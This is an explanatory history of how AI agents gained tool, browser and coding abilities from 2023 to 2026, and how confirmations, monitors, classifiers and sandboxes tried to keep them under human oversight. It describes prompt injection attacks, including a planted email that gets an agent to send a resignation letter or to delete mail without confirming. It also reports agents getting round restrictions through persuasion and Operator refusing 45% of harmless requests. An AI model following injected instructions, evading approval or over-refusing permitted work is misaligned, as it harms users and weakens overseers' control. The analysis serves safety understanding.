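While OpenAI was admitting plugin users from a waitlist, hobbyists were connecting GPT-4 to tools themselves. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released Auto-GPT for free on March 30, 2023. People ran it on their own computers and connected it to OpenAI's API. The user gave the agent a role and a few goals. Auto-GPT then prompted the model for a next step, such as searching the web or writing a file, carried it out, returned the result to the model and repeated the process. BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, used the model to add and reorder tasks on a to-do list as it ran.

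In April 2023, Auto-GPT paused for approval before every command by default. Users could approve several commands in advance, or turn on a "continuous" mode that ran without approval. The documentation warned that this mode was potentially dangerous and might never stop.

The programs attracted far more attention than their results justified. They often repeated themselves, lost track of the goal, or ran up API charges without finishing. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gave one general reason. An agent may need to take many correct actions in a row, so even infrequent errors add up. If each step works 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, an agent will finish a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. The paper still described GPT-4 as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks.

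OpenAI's usage policy at the time did not mention agents. Its bans on malware, fraud and other harmful activity applied to people running Auto-GPT as they did to anyone else, but it did not limit how many steps a program could take unsupervised. By then, Richards did not need OpenAI's permission to release Auto-GPT. The old production review, with its five-person threshold, might not have applied to it anyway, because each user ran a separate copy.

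### Function calling, June 2023

Developers could already carefully prompt a model to produce structured requests, but the results were unreliable. On June 13, 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trained to produce such requests, a feature it named function calling. In one example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a user types "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday," and the model produces a request to send an email, with the recipient and text filled in.

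OpenAI acknowledged that making tools and models work together safely was an open research problem. It cited a demonstration in which untrusted data from a tool caused a model to take unintended actions. Willison noted that this was prompt injection, though OpenAI hadn't used the term. OpenAI wrote that developers could protect their applications by using information only from trusted tools and by having the user confirm any action that affects the outside world, for example a purchase, an email or a public post.

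OpenAI advised developers using its API to have users confirm actions, but did not require it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, went slightly further and recommended "always building in a user confirmation flow" before actions that could have harmful side effects. As with human review of outputs, neither company could easily tell whether developers followed the advice.

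A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, summed up the recommended step as asking the user "are you sure?" Asking works fairly well when an attack produces an action obviously unrelated to the task, since a person who wanted a restaurant reservation will probably refuse to email 200 contacts. It works much less well if the attacker changes one digit of the account number in a payment the user expected to make.

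### Custom GPTs and the consequential flag

On November 6, 2023, OpenAI let subscribers build GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that they could share with others. A builder could add "actions" that connected a GPT to an outside service, for example to read a user's inbox or handle shopping orders. *Introducing GPTs* (2023) predicted that users would eventually let GPTs "take on real tasks in the real world" and said it was important to move toward this incrementally. GPTs replaced plugins, which OpenAI discontinued in April 2024, according to Coursera.

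ChatGPT carried out these actions, so OpenAI could build the confirmation into its own product. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describe a setting that let builders mark an action as "consequential." If the builder set it to true, as in OpenAI's example of booking and paying for a hotel room, ChatGPT had to ask the user to confirm every time. If the builder set it to false, the user also saw an "always allow" button and could skip later prompts. If the builder left the setting out, ChatGPT treated every request except GET requests as consequential. With these defaults, a user could permanently approve searches for tables at Rosa's but would normally have to approve each reservation.

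Microsoft adopted the same setting for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office work, and told developers to mark an action as consequential if it had side effects in another system.

The default was sensible but crude because it depended on the technical type of the request, so a $4,000 hotel booking and a new to-do item would both count as consequential. Builders also had a reason to change it, because repeated prompts annoy users. In the OpenAI forum thread *Custom GPTs*, a builder complained that ChatGPT asked for confirmation every time it sent text to the builder's own server, and another participant explained how to switch the setting to false. In *API permissions asked every time for GPT action*, the builder of a news GPT called the repeated "Allow this?" message "a poor user experience" and got the same advice.

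Both builders had fairly harmless actions in mind, but the builder of a hotel-booking GPT could have changed the setting just as easily. OpenAI's production notes mention no check on whether builders classified their actions honestly. The user would still have had to approve the first booking, but could then have turned off future approval requests with one click.

The message was also not ideal for approving a purchase. The builder in *Custom GPTs* quoted it as "Custom GPT wants to share this info with…," which shows users where their data is going but not what the action will do. OpenAI had introduced this choice at launch as a privacy protection. Someone could reasonably agree to share travel dates with a hotel website without realizing the room was nonrefundable.

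OpenAI later moved away from basing confirmations on the type of request. A reply on its behalf in *Action Confirmation for Read only tool* explains that a model now considers the whole conversation when deciding whether to show a confirmation, partly because a tool that only reads information can still leak a user's data to an outside server. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, the company is now replacing custom GPTs with what it calls plugins, starting with most affected business workspaces on December 11, 2026.

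### What the policies required

OpenAI's usage policy of February 15, 2023, combined its separate rules on content and on types of application. It required human review, by a qualified person, only for tailored legal or financial advice. It had no specific rules for models that sent messages, made bookings or spent money for a user.

OpenAI left most other decisions about human review to its business customers. Its *Business terms* (2023), dated November 14, made the customer solely responsible for how it used a model's output and for checking whether that output was accurate and appropriate, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate." A furniture shop could therefore decide not to review a model's replies about broken lamps, provided it accepted responsibility for any mistakes.

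OpenAI revised its usage policy on January 10, 2024, and, as Bai reported, the new version prohibited unauthorized actions on users' behalf. The same revision removed the ban on military uses and divided the policy into universal rules, rules for API developers and rules for people who built GPTs.

This rule probably covered only people who built GPTs, not everyone who built on the API. Bai described it as a rule for "GPT API users," which is ambiguous, but grouped it with rules that only make sense for GPTs, such as not misrepresenting a GPT's purpose. The policy of an unrelated company, Lunar AI (2024), also appears to be OpenAI's text with the product names changed. Its ban on "taking unauthorized actions on behalf of users" is in the section for people who build and share assistants inside the product, and is missing from the API section.

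If Lunar AI copied the structure faithfully, a GPT builder who booked a table without the user's permission broke a specific rule, while an API developer who did the same broke a rule only if the booking also violated a broader ban, such as those on fraud and illegal activity. The API section instead made developers responsible for designing how users interacted with the technology.

Lunar AI's version doesn't define "unauthorized," and the word can be difficult to apply. A user who asked for a table at 7:00 may or may not have authorized one at 7:30. Clicking "always allow" in January could count as permission for a purchase in March, or it could mean that the user was tired of seeing the prompt. Still, the rule made the user's permission the test of whether an action was acceptable, and asking for confirmation is an easy way to get permission for a particular action.

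OpenAI's current service terms also make users "solely responsible" for actions they request through apps in ChatGPT, such as making a restaurant reservation.

### The end user as reviewer

In 2021, OpenAI's staff checked applications before launch, and whoever published a model's text checked the text. By early 2024, the person most likely to check a model's action was the user who had requested it, such as a customer booking a table. The user did this after the model had chosen the action and, usually, seconds before the software carried it out.

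The customer can make some of these decisions better than OpenAI's staff. Nobody at OpenAI could know whether 7:30 was too late for the babysitter, and the customer sees the actual booking instead of a developer's demonstration. But most customers know much less than OpenAI's staff about prompt injection, and they cannot compare one suspicious request with thousands of others.

Confirmation also protects different people than OpenAI's old restrictions on tweet generators and open-ended writing tools, which were largely meant to protect those who received the output. Confirmation protects users from mistakes made on their behalf, but does little for anyone else, because a spammer will approve every email.

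### OpenAI's 2023 paper on governing agents

Shavit and colleagues wrote their December 2023 paper to start a discussion about what companies and users should have to do to keep agents safe. Its proposals were not binding on OpenAI's customers. The paper defined a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision." This definition draws no sharp line between a chatbot and an agent, and a system becomes more agentic as people supervise it less.

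In Shavit and colleagues' main example, a user who doesn't live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have declined to give it a credit card, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or organization to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, but they did not say which one.

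"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposed seven practices. Companies or users should test whether an agent is suitable for the task, restrict what it can do and require approval for some actions, and give it cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would prefer not to spend money. They should also make the agent's activity visible, have a second AI system monitor it, make the agent traceable to the person behind it, and make sure someone can always turn it off.

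Human approval was important to this plan because testing was immature. Until companies could reliably predict how an agent would behave, they might have to depend more on a person approving its high-stakes actions. But Shavit and colleagues worried that approval could become a "rubber stamp" if the person lacked the context to understand an action or had to decide many requests quickly. They asked whether minimum review times would help, and left open which actions should require approval and how to measure whether it was working.

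An agent might also get around a restriction. For example, it could use its permission to send email to persuade someone to do what it wasn't allowed to do itself. A user who approved the email might not see its purpose. Showing the user the model's written reasoning could help, but Shavit and colleagues cited early research in which models did not always rely on the reasoning they wrote down.

The paper's other practices could reduce the number of approvals. If the actions left for later review were easier to reverse, a user could get a log of everything the agent had done, which wouldn't slow the agent down much. An agent could stop periodically until a person reauthorized it. A monitoring model could read every step, which people would rarely have time to do. But running the monitor might double the cost, and a prompt injection that hijacked the agent could hijack the monitor too. Stopping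 an agent halfway through a job can also create problems. If it has invited only two of five people to a meeting, for instance, someone has to tell those two that the meeting may not happen.

Shavit and colleagues argue convincingly against relying heavily on approval, although they ran no experiments on how often users approve harmful actions. Frequent requests make approval less useful, and they also interrupt agents, which are most useful when they can do a lot of work without stopping. The obvious compromise is to ask only about serious actions, but then someone has to decide which actions are serious. In OpenAI's own product, a builder could make that decision by changing one setting.

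That June, OpenAI had recommended confirmations to developers partly as a defense against prompt injection. Surprisingly, Shavit and colleagues stated that none of their practices covered how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent, and that this would require new practices.

They also expected competition to weaken human oversight. A software company that believed its rival was using coding agents without supervision might do the same to avoid losing customers, even if both would have preferred to go slower. OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for further research on agents' effects and safety. Oversight was still a problem in July 2026, when Passi and Singh argued in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents require more than a human in the loop. They examined three other ways to oversee agents: auditing their work afterward, monitoring it in real time, and steering it along the way.

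## Late 2024 to 2025: Providers sell agents that operate a computer

Before late 2024, a model could usually act only through a connection that a developer had built for it. To reserve a table, for example, it needed a reservation function, so it couldn't book a restaurant that had only an ordinary website. An agent that operates a computer works from pictures of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can use almost any website or program that people can.

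### How an agent uses a screen

Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes the process as a loop. If a user asks for a table for two at Rosa's on Friday, the loop runs roughly as follows.

1. The software sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the restaurant's website.
2. The model returns an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen.
3. The software carries out the click.
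4. The software takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which chooses the next action.

The loop continues until the model finishes or needs the user. OpenAI's model also reasons in writing about the current and earlier screenshots before it acts, according to *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Anthropic had to train Claude to count pixels accurately so that it would click in the right place. Because Claude sees the screen as a series of screenshots, it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them, according to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*.

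Confirmations were harder to build for agents that operate a computer. When a model calls a reservation function, the function's name identifies the action. A click might open a menu or pay for a hotel room, so either the agent or a separate system has to interpret the page to determine which. Google uses a separate safety system that labels each proposed action as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked. OpenAI mainly trained the agent itself to recognize consequential steps and ask first, which meant it could fail to ask.

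### What the companies sold and what they held back

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic became the first leading provider to offer computer use to the public, in a beta test for developers. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) promoted it for repetitive office work, software testing and open-ended research. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explained that developers had to supply the computer. They therefore also decided whether a person had to approve any of Claude's actions. Anthropic advised them to begin with low-risk tasks. With a US election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

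The product was not very good yet. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use on which people score 70–75%. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photos of Yellowstone.

In December 2024, Google introduced Project Mariner, an experimental Chrome extension that could shop for the user. It could type, scroll and click only in the tab the user had open, and it asked for final confirmation before certain actions, according to MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases*. AI Agent Index's *Mariner* records that Google limited it to a waitlist of trusted testers.

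OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the US on January 23, 2025. *Introducing Operator* (2025) promoted it for filling out forms, ordering groceries and booking campsites, and named DoorDash, OpenTable and Uber among OpenAI's partners. OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant. OpenAI also blocked it from many gambling, adult, drug and gun websites. In OpenAI's trials, Operator made a shopping list in 10 of 10 attempts but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in 3 of 10.

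Six months later, OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool and a terminal to make ChatGPT agent, and offered it to Plus and Team subscribers as well. A sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) is to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four." OpenAI told users they were "always in control," but acknowledged that the new tools and larger audience made the overall risk higher than Operator's. The agent still refused bank transfers. OpenAI also turned off ChatGPT's memory, so attackers couldn't extract what the agent remembered about the user, and restricted what the terminal could download.

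Operator and ChatGPT agent worked in a remote browser, where users had to log in to each site. In the second half of 2025, companies began putting agents into the user's own browser. In August, Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers an extension that could manage calendars, draft email replies and handle expense reports. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* lists financial services, adult content and pirated content among the kinds of sites the company blocked.

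On October 21, OpenAI released Atlas, a complete browser with an agent mode for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) suggested giving the agent a recipe and having it order the ingredients. The agent couldn't run code, download files or install extensions, and Willison quotes a help page saying it couldn't access saved passwords either. Users could run it logged out or, as Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reported, decide site by site whether it could use their accounts. OpenAI has since discontinued Atlas.

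Google sold its computer-use model to developers that same month. Its terms went further than the advice OpenAI and Microsoft had given developers in 2023. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) required a developer or user to confirm payments, messages, changes to files and access to health or financial records, and it barred developers from bypassing a required confirmation. Google still relied on the developer's software to show someone the confirmation request.

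### How OpenAI tested Operator's safeguards

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) has the most detailed published evidence about these safeguards. OpenAI first ran the model without them on 100 prompts similar to those it expected from users, such as requests to shop or manage email. The model made 13 mistakes that were at least a nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly serious: an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order, two cases of removing labels from many emails at once, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

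The main protection was asking the user to confirm before the last step of a task. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's instructions for Operator, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. Operator was supposed to ask before submitting a purchase, deleting something or sending a message, but not before adding items to a cart. This reasonably saves the user's attention for the step that matters. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

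Operator also asked the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and OpenAI didn't record what the user typed during a takeover. This kept the password private, but the agent could still act in the account once the user had logged in. Operator stayed logged in between sessions by default, and Willison worried that users would forget to clear those logins.

OpenAI required users to watch Operator while it worked on email and other sensitive sites. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused and displayed a warning with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". This was fairly strict supervision, since earlier products had let users watch but had not required it. But the software could only check for activity on the page, so a user who moved the mouse now and then without paying attention would probably have passed. OpenAI reported no test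 of how many mistakes users caught this way.

Operator was trained to refuse some tasks even if the user was willing to approve them. It refused 94% of artificially generated high-risk requests, such as banking transactions, and 97% of requests for illegal activities or prohibited purchases. OpenAI had deliberately made it cautious, which made it considerably less useful. On a standard test of harmless requests, Operator wrongly refused 45%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

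Finally, a second model monitored the screen for prompt injection and paused Operator when it detected something suspicious. It caught all but one of 77 attacks that testers had created, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

### What a 92% confirmation rate means

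For every 1,000 actions that should need confirmation, Operator would take about 80 without asking, assuming a 92% confirmation rate and a mix of actions similar to the one in OpenAI's test.

Most of those 80 actions would do no harm, because the agent usually does what the user wanted. A rough estimate of the harm needs several more assumptions:

- each of 1,000 tasks ends in one consequential action
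- 5% of the tasks contain a serious mistake, as in OpenAI's trial of 100 prompts
- Operator is no more likely to skip the question when it has made a mistake
- the confirmation gives the user enough information to notice the mistake

There would then be 50 serious mistakes. Operator would ask the user about 46 of them and make the other 4 without asking. If the user catches nine out of ten of the 46, about 5 get through, for a total of 9 including the 4 made without asking. If the user catches only half, 23 get through, for a total of 27.

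On these assumptions, the user's attention matters more than the 8% of confirmations that Operator fails to request. OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, close to the result of this calculation if users catch nearly every mistake. But the system card describes no test in which ordinary users decided whether to approve the actions.

The assumptions are also shaky. Five serious mistakes in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. An agent that has misunderstood a page may be more likely to miss that the next click is consequential. A user could easily approve a medication reminder without checking the date.

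### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model based on o3, one of its reasoning models. OpenAI (2025) repeated the confirmation test and reported that the rate had risen to 94%, including every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compared both versions of Operator with the new agent. Higher percentages in the table are better.

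| Test | Operator, January model | Operator, May model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before an action that needed confirmation | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attempts to steal data from the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

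ChatGPT agent was better than the May version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse on the other four tests. The difference in confirmations is small, and OpenAI considered the 91% score an underestimate because the test had counted many correct responses as failures. The drop in refusals is more noticeable, as ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 2% for Operator.

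The confirmations probably made up for some of this. In a separate test of critical actions, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100% of financial transactions and changes to who could access a document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases behind these percentages, and 100% is much weaker evidence from 20 cases than from 2,000. The agent also passed all eight cases in a manual test for mistakenly sharing sensitive data, but an agent that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight.

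OpenAI kept the requirement that users watch the agent. Once the agent entered a sensitive site, the requirement applied for the rest of the task. OpenAI described several restrictions, including this one, as launch measures that it might revisit.

### Why the user's instructions were not enough

Under OpenAI's 2024 rule against unauthorized actions, what an agent was allowed to do depended on whether the user had permitted it. Prompt injection undermines that rule because an agent can follow someone else's instructions while logged in as the user. Models that called functions already had this problem, but they mostly read results from a few chosen services. A browser agent reads whatever is on the page, including advertisements, comments and emails from strangers.

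OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that OpenAI found using a model it had trained to write malicious text, test it on a simulated agent, read the agent's reasoning and try again. The model planted an email in a user's inbox telling the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI's agents are supposed to ask before sending email, but its account of the attack doesn't mention a confirmation.

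An attacker can also try to make the model skip the confirmation. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Relying on the model to ask has this weakness because text that can change what the model does can also stop it from checking with the user. Anthropic reported that its later defenses stopped this attack.

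OpenAI advised Atlas users to stay logged out where possible and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed." The advice is sensible, but users who follow it lose some of the convenience that OpenAI was selling.

### How often attacks succeeded

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded 62% of the time with no protection, 47% with only added instructions, and 23% after further training. With the May model, the rate fell to 20%. OpenAI reviewed the January model's remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

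Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, using an experimental autonomous mode in which Claude rarely asked for confirmation. New safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a smaller set of attacks designed for browsers, such as those using form fields that people can't see, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

By November 2025, Anthropic was testing a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, against software that combined known attack techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported an attack success rate of about 1%, which the company said was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic then made its browser extension available to everyone on its Max plan.

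These rates depend heavily on the attacker. In 2026, Anthropic switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, or 16.7% with the best safeguards from November 2025. The tests differed in other ways too, but the 1% figure did little to predict how Opus 4.5 would handle stronger attacks.

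Newer models did much better on the harder test. Without extra safeguards, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5. With the current safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress, though a future set of attacks could show that these rates are too optimistic, as happened with the earlier 1%. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but that figure comes from an internal test of known techniques.

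OpenAI's recent results are less encouraging for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks sent directly through chat, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Google's 2025 model card named prompt injection as a risk but gave no success rates. The companies used different attacks and counted successes differently, so these figures can't show whose agent is safest.

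### The policy compared with the sales pitch

OpenAI did not write a new usage policy for its agents. It applied the existing one and published a page of guidance, which it updated for the launch of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) tells users not to:

- make automated decisions without human involvement in sensitive areas such as credit, employment, housing, insurance and law enforcement
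- automate stock trading or other investment transactions
- impersonate others without consent, or conceal the role of AI in an interaction
- get around rate limits or safety measures

These rules mostly didn't conflict with what OpenAI was selling. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT agent's ability to build the financial models that junior investment bankers make, but users weren't allowed to have it buy shares. It could search for a townhouse, but a landlord couldn't let it choose a tenant. OpenAI was also working with the city of Stockton to help residents sign up for services, which is different from letting an agent decide who qualifies. In each case the agent could prepare work or apply for something on the user's behalf, and the rule protected people affected by someone else's decision.

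The rule on concealment is harder to reconcile with the product. When an agent emails a plumber from the user's account, the message appears to come from the user. The guidance doesn't specify whether the email has to mention the agent. If leaving the agent out counts as concealment, many ordinary uses would break the rule.

"Human involvement" is also vague. It could mean that a person approves each loan rejection, or that someone set up the task and reviews the results at the end of the week. The guidance has no general rule that users must supervise the agent or check its purchases. OpenAI built those requirements into the product, where it could enforce them directly and loosen them later without changing the usage policy.

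### The case for releasing the agents, and the objections

Anthropic argued in October 2024 that it was better to introduce computer use while models were still too weak to pose catastrophic risks, so that companies could learn to handle the safety problems before the risks grew. It repeated part of this argument for Claude for Chrome and added that internal tests couldn't reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make. Anthropic also considered the safety problems urgent because other companies' browser agents were already appearing.

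This argument has some merit, since OpenAI's testers found attacks that its monitor had missed, and Anthropic now trains Claude on attacks it has seen in real use. But the argument supports a small trial better than a wide release. Anthropic began its browser pilot with 1,000 people and waited for better results before expanding it. OpenAI had promised to bring Operator's abilities to more subscribers once it was confident in their safety, and then did so through a product that it said carried a higher overall risk.

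When OpenAI described Operator's defenses against prompt injection, Willison wrote "Color me skeptical" and advised users to start a fresh session for each task so that the agent couldn't access their old logins. The following month, Rehberger showed that a web page could trick Operator into leaking a private email address from an account the user had logged in to. After Anthropic's August announcement, Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to imagine when releasing such agents would be a good idea without completely reliable protection.

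Anthropic had measured that rate in a mode it didn't recommend, and confirmations would have stopped some of the attacks. Still, Willison is right that a security failure rate is worse than an ordinary error rate of the same size. An attacker can keep trying, and can send the same email to thousands of people. If each attempt has an independent 11.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten different attempts works is about 70%. At 1% per attempt, it is just under 10%, and at 0.3%, it is about 3%.

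OpenAI warned users of its Atlas browser that attackers might get past its safeguards and "take actions as you on logged in sites," and wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'." It compared the problem to scams, which also can't be eliminated. The comparison is fair, but unlike most scam victims, an agent's user may never see the deceptive message.

Users had the opposite complaint, that the agents needed too much attention. Futurism quoted an early Operator user who found it "simply too slow" and was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. An agent that orders groceries saves little time if its user has to watch every click. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said it would keep adjusting how much user oversight it required, to make the product more useful while keeping it safe.

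When Anthropic released Claude in Chrome to all paying subscribers in 2026, it stopped requiring users to approve every action. A classifier now checks each action against the user's original request and blocks those that don't match, using a mechanism from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users can turn this off and approve actions themselves. Anthropic's test results reasonably suggest that the classifier detects attacks better than a tired user does, but it can't check actions against a preference the user never mentioned, such as having to be home by nine for the babysitter.

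## 2025–2026: Coding agents and the move away from approving every step

In August 2021, OpenAI released Codex, a code-writing model, and updated its guidelines for developers to cover code generation. Codex returned code, and a programmer decided whether to put it into a program and run it. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Codex, an API for translating natural language into code*, OpenAI suggested code review and careful documentation to reduce the model's risks. For a model sold through an API, it also suggested user review, limits on use cases, monitoring and rate limits.

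OpenAI still recommends that a person review a model's output before anyone uses it, and calls this "especially critical" for high-stakes fields and for code generation. But the product it now calls Codex, like Anthropic's Claude Code, is an agent that edits files on the programmer's computer, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again. A person can review the finished code, but by then the agent may have run dozens of commands that don't appear in it. Claude Code originally dealt with this by asking permission before most steps. During 2026, both companies handed many of those approval decisions to a second AI model.

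### What a coding agent may do without asking

Suppose a programmer at the furniture shop asks an agent to find out why the website charges twice for delivering a lamp. The agent has to read the shop's code, change it and run tests. It might also download a software package or publish the fix to the live website. The table shows how the two products normally treat these steps, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

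| Step | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, usual preset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the code | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | A second model decides | Runs in a sandbox |
| Download a package | Asks | A second model decides | Asks |
| Publish to the live website | Asks | Blocked by default | Asks |

Claude Code has four more modes. In one, Claude can edit the project's files freely but still asks before running most other commands. In plan mode, Claude researches the problem and proposes a solution, but can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. In a third mode, Claude can use only the tools the user approved in advance. The fourth, bypass mode, removes nearly all checks, and Anthropic recommends using it only inside an isolated container or virtual machine.

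Codex has a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when it must ask for approval. Under the "untrusted" policy, Codex asked before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired that policy in August 2026, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). Cautious users can still choose read-only mode, in which Codex asks before it edits a file or runs a command.

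Users can also loosen the rules one command at a time, by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing a rule that always allows commands beginning with certain words. A rule that allows the shop's test command is narrow, but one that allows everything beginning with "python" covers almost anything, because the agent can write and run any program in the Python programming language.

### How people answered the prompts

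Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The more approval prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. They approved about 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, a much higher rate than for commands. That may be partly because a plan is easier to judge than a line of shell code, and partly because people reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

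Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

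The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so the 13.6% figure may be too low for programmers protecting their own databases. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during the session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Many users had largely stopped answering approval prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python." One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

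### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience, using data from before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

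Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, concluding that they "don't intervene much more often." The reasons for interrupting partly support the skeptical reading. The most common was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People were mostly steering the work, and the study doesn't show how many dangerous actions they stopped. It also can't show whether individual users grew more trusting or the least trusting users left before reaching 750 sessions.

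The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' trust and ambition contributed to it along with better models. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

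People were also less involved in the harder tasks that other companies ran through Anthropic's API. In Claude's classification of the data, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Much of that increase presumably comes from removing the approval prompts, so it isn't strong evidence of a similar rise in users' trust.

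### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Within those limits the agent can work without asking, because the operating system stops it from going further. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the version that Claude Code gained in October 2025. When the agent tests its lamp fix, the process is roughly this:

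1. Claude issues the test command, and the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to it and to every program it starts.
2. The command can change files in the project's folder but nowhere else on the computer.
3. If it tries to use the internet, the request goes to a separate program outside the sandbox, which checks the destination against a list of approved ones.
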